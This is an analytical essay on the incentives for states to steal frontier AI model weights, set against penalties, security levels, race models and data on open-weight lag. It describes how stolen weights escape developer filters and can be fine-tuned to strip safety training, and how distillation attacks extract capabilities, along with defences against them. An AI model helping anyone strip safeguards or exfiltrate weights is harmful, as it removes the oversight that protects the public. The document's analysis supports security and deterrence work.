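# Stealing Frontier AI Model Weights: What a State Stands to Gain and Lose

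## The choice a state faces

Model weights are the numbers that make up a finished AI model. They start out more or less random. During training, the developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output becomes useful. The weights are then fixed, and they contain most of what the developer paid for. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model.

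Frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached at the time) matter to governments because they have military and intelligence uses, most obviously in hacking. The leading ones come from a few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access over the internet but keep the weights private. A state without a model of that quality can try to train one, use a weaker open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download), or steal one. Public discussion is mostly about China stealing from the United States, and most of the available evidence concerns those two countries, but the same reasoning applies to any state.

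### What a thief gets, and what stays behind

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why the weights are the main thing to guard. A rival that trains its own model needs chips, data and accumulated knowledge of training techniques. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout the weights fit into, and computing power for inference, which means running the trained model. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because an engineer can remember it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

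A frontier model's weights are expensive to produce, but they are a file that could fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Because the file runs to terabytes, a developer is more likely to notice someone copying it than copying a memo. The developer still has the original after the theft and can go on selling its model, perhaps without knowing about the theft. No later settlement can restore the secret, because nobody can prove that the last copy has gone. Penalties can therefore deter this kind of theft or retaliate for it, but they can't recover what was taken.

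A state that steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that sells access can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. Some of a model's restraint comes from training and so is stored in the weights, but the new owner can weaken it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of new data. The rest comes from separate filters that run on the developer's servers and are not stolen with the weights. In the summer of 2026, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's widely available model Claude Fable 5 had exactly the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which was so skilled at hacking that Anthropic offered it by invitation only. The difference was that Fable 5 had broader filters, so anyone who stole its weights would have had the restricted model.

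A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't get the means of making the next model. The developer keeps the training data, the training code, the chips, and the staff with their unwritten know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes, however, that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. The thief can run the stolen model, alter it and put it to work at once, but the developer keeps working towards a better one.

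### Distillation and stolen documents

People often use "stealing AI" for two other practices, and they call for different calculations.

One option is distillation, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as training in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The distiller sends the teacher many questions through ordinary paid access or fraudulent accounts, then trains its own model on the answers, without accessing the teacher's weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American security agencies accused China-based companies of doing this to US frontier models.

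Stealing a model's weights gives a state the whole model, while distillation transfers only some of its abilities and requires a decent model to start from and chips to train it on. The original's safeguards may be lost either way, as *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them. But distillation takes many transcripts, which gives the developer time to respond. Anthropic counts an attack as successful from roughly 10,000 transcripts, if they also bring a real improvement in areas such as coding or hacking. A developer can make the transcripts less useful by showing users only summaries of the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested such defences by training other models on the transcripts, the benefit fell clearly for coding and hacking, with mixed results for biology. Developers have no comparable way to make weights less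 useful once they have been stolen.

The other practice is stealing methods, by taking documents or listening to people talk. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard certain insights as more strategically valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. A state that had obtained this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but it could have improved every model it trained from then on.

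Stolen methods are useful only to a state with the chips, data and engineers to apply them. The weaker a country's own AI industry, the more valuable the weights therefore seem to be relative to the methods, provided it can get the chips to run them. China has strong developers of its own, so it may gain more from the methods, and for longer. That is a reason for some caution about treating the weights as its obvious first target.

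### The penalties on offer

The leading developers are American, so most of the penalties a thief would consider are American too. There are five to know about.

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties that can receive US-controlled goods and technology only under licence, which the department usually refuses. For some listed companies, the restriction also covers goods made abroad with American technology, which matters a great deal to a company that needs advanced chips. Listing cuts off supply, but it doesn't freeze a listed party's money or stop Americans from buying what it sells.

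The US Treasury imposes blocking sanctions, which freeze any assets the target has under US jurisdiction and bar US persons, including banks, from dealing with it. Because so much international business uses dollars and American banks, a blocked company can lose lenders and customers even in countries that have imposed no sanctions.

Congress wrote the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, for cases close to this one. The president must report to Congress on foreign persons who knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, where the theft poses a serious threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Because the act covers those who benefit from theft, it would reach an AI company that received stolen weights from an intelligence service but did no hacking. A company in the report faces at least five sanctions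 from a menu that includes blocking, export restrictions and limits on American loans, and an individual faces blocking and a visa ban. The president can waive the sanctions in the national interest.

Chip export controls apply to a whole country. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the limits several times. These controls limit how much work a stolen model can do. But they apply whether or not anyone steals, so China already suffers most of the harm they cause. Only a further tightening in response to a theft would count as an additional penalty, meaning harm that the state suffers because it stole.

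Indictments are criminal charges against named people. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign government, with long prison terms. An employee in California who copies files has good reason to fear prosecution, but an intelligence officer who stays in their own country will probably never be tried. For the officer, an indictment mostly means public exposure and an end to foreign travel.

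These measures all require attribution, which means establishing who carried out the theft with enough confidence to act on it. Apart from the chip controls, they fall on particular companies and people, and the state behind those companies and people feels the effect indirectly. The country that imposes the measures also loses something, such as its own companies' sales. That loss affects whether the threat is credible, meaning whether the target believes the country will carry it out anyway.

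### How exposed the weights are

If developers could keep the weights safe, the size of the penalty would hardly matter. The usual measure of their security is a five-level scale from RAND's 2024 report, with each level defined by the strongest attacker a developer could probably hold off. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop a competent professional working opportunistically. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

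The *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI stand at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the story (*China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, Reuters via The Jerusalem Post). Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they are "not even fully" at level 3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

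The objection is fair about the exact grade, but it matters less to the broader point, which Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report. The company said its current protections are not meant to cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using previously unknown techniques, and that no frontier developer meets the standard of security that would cover them. It also expects the problem to get worse, because attackers are improving faster than defences, new data centres add places to attack, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison as developers close off distillation and check their customers more strictly.

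Companies also cannot secure their models quickly. In 2024 RAND judged it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and thought the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and install. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a study of data-centre security, warned in TIME's 2025 article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites might be impossible to retrofit. Rosen proposes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and letting fewer employees near sensitive information, but Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models. Companies racing their competitors will be reluctant to accept that delay. So for at least the next few years, the United States has to rely partly on making theft unattractive.

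As of December 2025, no state had been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights, and no confirmed case appears to have surfaced in 2026 either. The accounts of the *Financial Times* story describe exposure but mention no theft. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irretrievably, pointing to a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024, but neither was a known state operation. In an incident that came to light in April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers obtained a key that let them use Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable models. They could query it for about two weeks, but nobody took the weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

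It is debatable how much comfort to take from the lack of a publicly known theft. A successful thief would keep quiet. A developer that discovered a theft might also keep quiet for commercial or legal reasons, and a government might do so to avoid revealing how it knew. Without a known case, nobody has yet seen how the United States would respond to one.

### What the state has to weigh

A government considering the theft has to estimate four things: how much the stolen model would add to the home-grown or open-weight models it can already run; how fast that advantage would shrink as better models appear; how likely the victim is to detect the theft, attribute it and decide to act; and how much the additional penalty would hurt. Roughly, theft is worthwhile on average if the total gain over the time the advantage lasts exceeds the probability of punishment multiplied by the harm the punishment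 would do.

A government could probably decide whether to steal an ordinary commercial secret by roughly estimating the gains and losses. AI may be different, because some governments may come to believe they are in a race for decisive capability, meaning AI so powerful that the first state to hold it could gain a lasting advantage over all others. A few months' use of a rival's best model might then seem worth almost any fine, blacklisting or loss of trade. It is unclear whether the United States, or anyone else, could credibly threaten a penalty large enough to outweigh that expected gain.

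## Formal models of theft, punishment and racing

The economist Gary Becker developed the standard way to analyse a decision about whether to steal. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of a 1968 paper, he treated crime as an ordinary decision, without relying on theories of criminal character. He argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. This description fits a government deciding whether to steal a model's weights at least as well as it fits a burglar, because the government employs people to estimate the odds.

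### The break-even penalty

In Becker's model, an offender gains Y from an offence. The courts convict with probability p, and the offender then loses f, which includes any prison term converted into money. The offender's expected utility, or average satisfaction, is pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where U converts money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, who values a certain $1 million the same as an even chance of $2 million or nothing, this simplifies to Y − pf. The offence is then worthwhile if Y − pf is more than the offender could have made honestly.

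Stealing weights needs two more terms, because the operation might fail and it costs something to mount. With those added, theft pays on average if

sV − C > qP

Here s is the chance that the theft succeeds, V is the value the stolen model adds for the state over the models it could already run, and C is the cost of the operation. The chance that the victim catches the state and punishes it is q, and P is the additional penalty.

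Dividing by q gives the break-even penalty, (sV − C)/q, above which a thief loses on average. Because the formula divides by q, a country that rarely catches or punishes thieves needs very large penalties to deter them.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a stolen model gives a state a lead worth $2 billion a month at first, and that this value falls at a constant rate to zero over seven months as better models appear. V is then the area of a triangle seven months long and $2 billion high, which is half of 7 × 2, or $7 billion. Suppose also that the theft has a 50% chance of success, the operation costs $0.1 billion, and the chance of punishment is 30%. The expected gain is 0.5 × 7 − 0.1, or $3.4 billion. Dividing by 0.3 gives a break-even penalty of about $11 billion.

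Suppose the state also believes it is in a race for decisive capability. It values winning at $10 trillion and thinks the stolen weights would improve its chance of winning by one percentage point. That adds $100 billion to V, bringing it to $107 billion, and raises the break-even penalty to about $178 billion.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest of the first example as it was. All the figures are invented.

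| Change to the first example | V ($ billion) | Break-even penalty ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 11 |
| Operation costs $1 billion | 7 | 8 |
| Chance of success is 90% | 7 | 21 |
| Lead lasts 14 months | 14 | 23 |
| State needs two months to get the model running | 3.6 | 6 |
| Chance of punishment is 60% | 7 | 6 |
| Chance of punishment is 10% | 7 | 34 |
| Chance of the decisive prize improves by 0.1 points | 17 | 28 |
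| Chance of the decisive prize improves by 1 point | 107 | 178 |

The cost of the operation matters least, since making it ten times as expensive lowers the break-even penalty by only about a quarter. The lead is worth most at the beginning, so a thief who loses the first two of seven months to delay loses almost half the value.

The developers' weak security is a reason to set the chance of a successful theft high, but the value of the lead may be low. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the secrets a state has already extracted may lag behind the frontier.

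The decisive prize outweighs everything else. Raising the chance of winning it by 0.07 percentage points would be worth as much as the whole seven-month lead. If the theft raised that chance by one point, even a penalty that was certain would have to exceed $53 billion to deter the state. Nobody can measure such small changes in probability, and an official who guesses 0.1 points will reach a very different answer from one who guesses 1 point. The result therefore depends mostly on what a government believes about the race, and much less on the facts about the stolen model.

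The $10 trillion is also invented, but it isn't far-fetched. In the RAND study *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compared a world that develops autonomous AI agents with one that uses AI only as a tool. Forgoing the agents through 2045 cost, on average, 1.2 to 2.8 times existing annual GDP, or $24 trillion to $56 trillion for an economy producing $20 trillion a year. This is the value of having the technology at all, and coming first would be worth less if the loser gets it soon afterwards. The estimate also leaves out military power, which might matter more to a government than income.

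In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker showed that this holds only for offenders who are indifferent to risk. Those who dislike risk respond more to a harsher penalty, and those who like it respond more to a higher chance of conviction. Becker cites research on seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, which suggests that the offenders liked risk. It is unclear whether governments do too, but one that thinks it is losing a race may well, and better detection would then deter it more than harsher sanctions would.

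### Which losses count

P includes only the penalty added because of the theft. Suppose the United States catches a thief and imposes measures that cost the thief $15 billion, but $9 billion of that comes from chip controls that Washington was about to tighten anyway. P is then $6 billion, well below the break-even penalty of $11 billion, even though Washington could truthfully announce the full $15 billion.

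A country therefore weakens its own threat each time it uses a measure for some other purpose. In the worst case, the other state expects the harshest treatment whatever it does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a series of games about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work humans do. In the simplest game, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Root doesn't discuss penalties for theft, but if China expected the United States to sabotage its AI programme anyway, an American threat to do so in response to a theft would add nothing to P.

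To deter theft, penalties also have to take effect before the race ends. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) treats the arrival of AGI as a single event that ends the game. A government in such a race has little reason to care about sanctions that would hurt only afterward, because a winner may be strong enough to ignore them and a loser would have more serious problems. If a $12 billion penalty is spread evenly over ten years and the state expects someone to win after three, only $3.6 billion of it counts in the state's decision. Trade restrictions tend to work slowly, so this discount could be large.

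The race may well not have a finish of this kind. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower. It also ends the race when the first country reaches the final milestone, but describes this as an assumption, not a result. In an alternative version, both countries continue until each has reached that milestone. A government that expects the race to continue like this should also expect to be trading and borrowing years after the theft, so the whole $12 billion counts.

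### Whether the victim would carry out the threat

So far we have treated the chance of punishment as a fixed number, but it depends on a choice by the victim. The simplest model of this is a game with three moves. First, the United States threatens to punish theft. The other state then decides whether to steal. If it does, and the United States can prove it, the United States decides whether to punish or let the matter drop. Both sides can think ahead, so we solve the game by starting with the last move and working backwards.

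Suppose that in the first example, where the break-even penalty was about $11 billion, the 30% chance of punishment assumes the United States always acts when it has proof. The United States threatens a $12 billion penalty, which looks large enough to deter the theft. But carrying out the threat would cost it $4 billion in lost sales and retaliation, and it would gain only $3 billion from discouraging later thieves and making the stolen model harder to use. Once the weights are gone, punishing would leave the United States $1 billion worse off, so it would choose not to. The other state expects this and therefore steals the weights.

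If the United States gained $5 billion by punishing the theft, it would do so. The other state, knowing this, would not steal the weights, and the United States would not have to carry out its threat. In practice, the other state can only guess at these figures. If it thinks the United States would act half the time, the chance of punishment falls from 30% to 15%, and the break-even penalty doubles to about $23 billion.

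Becker distinguishes fines from punishments such as prison. A fine costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, because somebody else receives what the offender pays, while prison harms the prisoner and also costs everyone else money. Sanctions and export bans are more like prison, since they hurt both sides. If imposing a penalty costs the punisher a third of its value, as in the example, then the $178 billion penalty needed to outweigh a small chance of a decisive prize would cost the United States about $59 billion. The penalties large enough to deter a state in a race are therefore also the least credible.

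The United States would also have more at stake in such a race, but this gives it more reason to punish the theft only if punishing improves its position. Freezing a bank's assets after the theft would not slow down the stolen model, while cutting off chips might. Threats to limit what the thief can do with the weights are therefore more believable than threats that would only hurt the thief. A government can also make its threats more believable by limiting its own discretion, for instance with a law that requires sanctions, though a power to waive them weakens this effect.

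A threat to punish theft also implies a promise not to punish a state that refrains, because a state that expects the same treatment either way has no reason to hold back. The promise can also include a reward. *IAEA Solution* (2022) models a technology race in which the leader shares some of its advances with a laggard, who in return stays away from the most dangerous technologies. Whether such a bargain can hold depends on the gap between the two, which under some conditions must be neither too small nor too large.

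The same idea applies to theft. Suppose the United States gave a state some benefit worth R, such as legal access to chips or models, and withdrew it on proof of theft. The state would then compare its expected gain with q(P + R), so the threat of losing $5 billion in benefits would deter it as much as $5 billion in extra sanctions. The United States would have to be able to give the benefit safely to a rival in AI, which rules out much of what the rival wants most.

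### How long a stolen lead stays valuable

In the worked example, the lead ran out after seven months. The actual lag between leading and following AI models has to be measured, but two formal models by Tobias Sytsma at RAND help explain why leads might shrink or grow.

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, asks how long governments can keep a dangerous AI capability away from people they don't trust. Each actor compares the value of the capability with the cost of getting it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, that cost tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, so stopping them takes more work even if policy stays the same. Export controls and similar measures raise the cost and delay acquisition, but they may not contain the capability permanently. Sytsma recommends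 using the delay to build defences and to control the other things a person needs to turn an AI model into a weapon.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of matching any fixed level of AI capability falls dramatically over time, while the cost of training the best model keeps rising.

Neither Sytsma nor Toner applies this to state theft, but some inferences follow. A state that wants a particular capability can often get it by waiting, so V for an ageing model is small, and even a modest penalty might make waiting the better choice. Stealing the newest model saves more money with each generation, though only until the next one appears. States should therefore be most tempted to steal the newest models. The growing number of would-be acquirers that Sytsma describes also affects q. If more states and groups are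 trying to get a capability, investigators can give less attention to each, and each thief is less likely to be punished.

The counterproliferation model concerns access to a capability. A state in a race cares more about whether the leader's advantage will last, which is the subject of Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. There Sytsma models two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, after the arrival of AI that can replace human labour. The model tracks three gaps between them: in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware they have to run it. The equation for quality is, in words:

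change in quality gap = initial advantage + λ × quality gap + β × gap in use

The initial advantage fades after a set period. If λ is negative, the follower tends to catch up by copying and learning; at −0.14 a year, the gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. If λ is positive, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI and the gap widens further, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The β term represents how a bloc learns more about improving AI by running more of it.

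A gap can also grow when λ is negative. Better AI encourages wider use, which improves the AI further, and this loop may widen the gap faster than the follower can close it. Alternatively, the leader may spend its extra income on hardware that the follower can't afford.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 20% of them the two blocs tended back towards parity, and this share barely changed with the length of the head start. A longer head start did make extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly, the leader reached 100 times the follower's income in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and in 62% with a 24-month one. About 96% of these 100-fold gaps involved an intelligence explosion. In many of the other diverging runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

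These percentages depend on the values Sytsma chose for λ and should not be read as the odds of a decisive advantage. Sytsma drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. The upper limit rests on rough assumptions about how much automated research would speed up progress and how much of the gain rivals would fail to copy. Sytsma presents the results as patterns that hold across many assumptions, not as forecasts. The more useful finding is that the same head start can fade or grow, depending on the feedback behind it.

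Sytsma also tested policies that the follower adopts once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest, a package that slowed the leader's research and hardware expansion, prevented 93% of the 100-fold gaps that arose without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of those that involved one. Acting early raised the second figure to about 25%. In general, early action prevented more gaps than forceful action taken later.

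The model combines all the ways that technology spreads and has no separate term for theft. One way to add theft is as a sudden, one-time cut in the quality gap. If λ is negative, the gap was already closing and the theft only speeds that up. If λ is positive, the gap starts growing again right after the theft, so one theft wouldn't change who was pulling ahead. At the top of Sytsma's range for λ, with the other terms left out, a gap halved by theft would return to its original size in about 17 months. The theft could still be valuable if the state used that time well.

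A steady series of thefts would work like faster copying and push λ down, perhaps below zero. Likewise, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the spread of knowledge closes a fixed share of the gap each month, and regular theft would increase that share. A state hoping to win a race by stealing would therefore need to steal repeatedly, risking punishment each time. If each theft independently carried a 30% chance of punishment, the state would have only a 17% chance of getting through five unpunished. Deterrence may therefore work better against repeated theft than against a single theft, as long as the victim responds early enough to matter.

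In Sytsma's model, hardware also limits how much a bloc can use its AI, so a state short of chips would gain less from the same theft.

### When each side expects the other to race

A state may also steal because it expects its rival to use any means available. The usual model of this situation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Abraham and colleagues built such a model for the race to AGI.

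Two countries choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means spending less effort on reducing risks. The first to develop it receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents shared dangers such as loss of control over the AI or a war between great powers.

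Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline pace. Accelerating improves a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it brings on the cost c. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries bear c anyway, so speeding up costs nothing more and always pays. The outcome therefore depends on whether

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If so, both countries accelerate, although both would prefer that neither did. If c is larger, neither country wants to accelerate first, so a cautious pace on both sides is stable. A race is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same. Which of the two occurs then depends on whether the countries trust each other and can check on each other.

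Abraham and colleagues don't model theft, but it can be added to their model as another way to improve the chance of winning. If theft improves that chance by one percentage point and A − B is $10 trillion, the left-hand side comes to $100 billion, the same amount that the decisive prize added to V earlier. A shared danger stops deterring a country once it believes its rival is racing, because it will suffer the consequences regardless, whereas a penalty can still deter it because the penalty falls on the thief alone. In principle, a large enough expected penalty could make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, but with these numbers it would have to exceed $100 billion for a theft that is certain to succeed.

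In a second version the countries choose again in each round, and AGI may or may not arrive. They can now agree to go slowly and threaten to race for good if either breaks the agreement. This works only if they can detect cheating, and it works better the longer they expect the game to last. When neither country reacts to what the other did in earlier rounds, caution is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c)

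is smaller than the benefit per round of staying cautious instead of speeding up alone, where p is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round. If the chance of arrival is 1% per round, the first factor is about 0.01. If it is 50%, the factor is 1, and the temptation to accelerate weighs about a hundred times as much. For theft, this suggests that threats to end future cooperation work best while AGI seems distant and lose their force as it seems to get closer. That is a problem for deterrence, because those late stages are also when the weights would be most tempting.

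In the model, both countries have the same information and payoffs, which is a poor description of a thief and its victim. The thief is usually behind, and it may know things about its own espionage that the victim doesn't. Abraham and colleagues also leave out the possibility that the second country benefits from the first one's work. If coming second is worth nearly as much as coming first, A − B is small, and there is much less reason to race or steal.

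In Root's later games, powerful new weapons, the option of striking first and repeated play made the rivalry between the United States and China less stable. But when Root added risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous AI, conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation could appear. The two governments might then agree to keep powerful weights away from terrorists and smaller states. Agreeing not to steal from each other would be harder, because a theft by either country wouldn't necessarily spread the weights to a third party.

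### How leaders weigh the odds

All of these calculations average over possible outcomes, but leaders may not think that way. In *Modeling Decisionmaking of Potential Proliferators as Part of Developing Counterproliferation Strategies*, a RAND study of leaders considering weapons of mass destruction, Arquilla and Davis (1993) assumed that leaders look at the most likely, best and worst outcomes of each option.

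Applied to weights, this approach can favour either theft or restraint. A leader whose worst case is a rival with decisive capability may accept sanctions to reduce that danger, even when restraint is better on average. But if the worst case is that the theft starts a war or an economic collapse, the leader may refuse to steal even when the break-even formula favours theft. An American official setting a penalty would need to know which of these fears is stronger, and no estimate of V would show that.

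The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, though in practice some people in a country gain from a theft while others lose. An intelligence service might win praise and a larger budget for stealing the weights, while exporters and AI companies lose customers and suppliers. If the service can act alone, it may go ahead with a theft that leaves the country as a whole worse off.

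## Data on how quickly frontier models are overtaken

The worked example used an invented lead of seven months, which happens to match a widely quoted estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

A state can use a lag like this to estimate how long a stolen model would stay better than any model it could otherwise run. For most states, the alternative is the best open-weight model. China can also use its own companies' private models, so a stolen model would lose its advantage at least as early for China as for other states.

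### How researchers measure the lag

Most estimates use the same method. A researcher scores many models on one scale, notes when a follower's model came out, and finds the first day a leader's model scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two dates.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind, using a scale from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears, and an average doesn't show this variation. Among older models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind. Amazon's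 Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

The hard part is building the scale, because a test that challenges a strong model reveals little about a weak one. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, adapted a method that examiners use to compare students. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

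p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model solves a task half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

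Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch's *Open-weight models* tracks hacking separately. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested hacking by giving models 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to break into. The GLM models in the table come from the Chinese company Z.ai.

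| Estimate | Follower | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | General | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including hacking | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
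| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 |

### Why the estimates disagree

How far behind a model appears depends heavily on which benchmarks the researcher chooses. When Moonshot announced an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described how government testers had given models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest models turned an average of 20 flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target's machine, while Kimi K3 managed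 none. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind by Raschka's general measure, but an intelligence service that wanted a model for hacking would have found the gap much wider.

Companies can also tune their models to well-known tests, deliberately or not. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest (97% to 100%) but scored much lower on a private benchmark that involved rewriting software tools in another programming language (44% to 78%). CAISI is an American agency and might welcome evidence of an American lead, but it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance.

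*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar split. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Tuning for the public benchmarks probably explains part of the difference, though the private ones may also cover different skills. I expect the private results to be the better guide, because a thief wants the model for real work, which developers can't tune for as they can for a public benchmark.

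A follower can also seem to have caught up only because a benchmark has become too easy, with several models scoring near 100%. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, therefore compared models era by era. By that measure, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

None of these estimates covers unreleased models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, a thief who copies it immediately gets a lead three months longer than the published lag implies. Followers also have unreleased models, which shortens that lead. Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on October 23. Moonshot published the weights 12 days later.

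### What a thief would have gained from GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, and the first open-weight model to clearly beat that score was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, on April 20, 2026, with 151.6. A state that stole GPT-5's weights on release day and could run them at once would have had a better model than the open-weight ones for about eight and a half months. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5 suggests a lead of nearly the same length.

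| Date | Best open-weight model | Score | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Qwen3-235B (July version) | 145.8 | 4.2 |
| December 1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 3.5 |
| January 27, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| April 20, 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | −1.6 |

The lead barely shrank for almost four months and then disappeared quickly. The worked example assumed that the lead shrank at a constant rate. If each point of lead is worth the same amount per day, the thief would have gained about one and a half times as much as under that assumption. The dates are uncertain because Epoch's margin of error for GPT-5 runs from about 146 to 158. Kimi K2.5 may already have matched GPT-5 in January, which would cut the advantage to less than six months.

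The standard method would have given a shorter lag of five months, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the first leading model to beat Kimi K2.6's score, was released five months before Kimi K2.6. But Kimi K2.6 still hadn't matched Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153.5. The leaders advance in jumps, so the method tends to pair a follower with a somewhat better model. A published lag can therefore understate how long a stolen model stays ahead of the alternatives.

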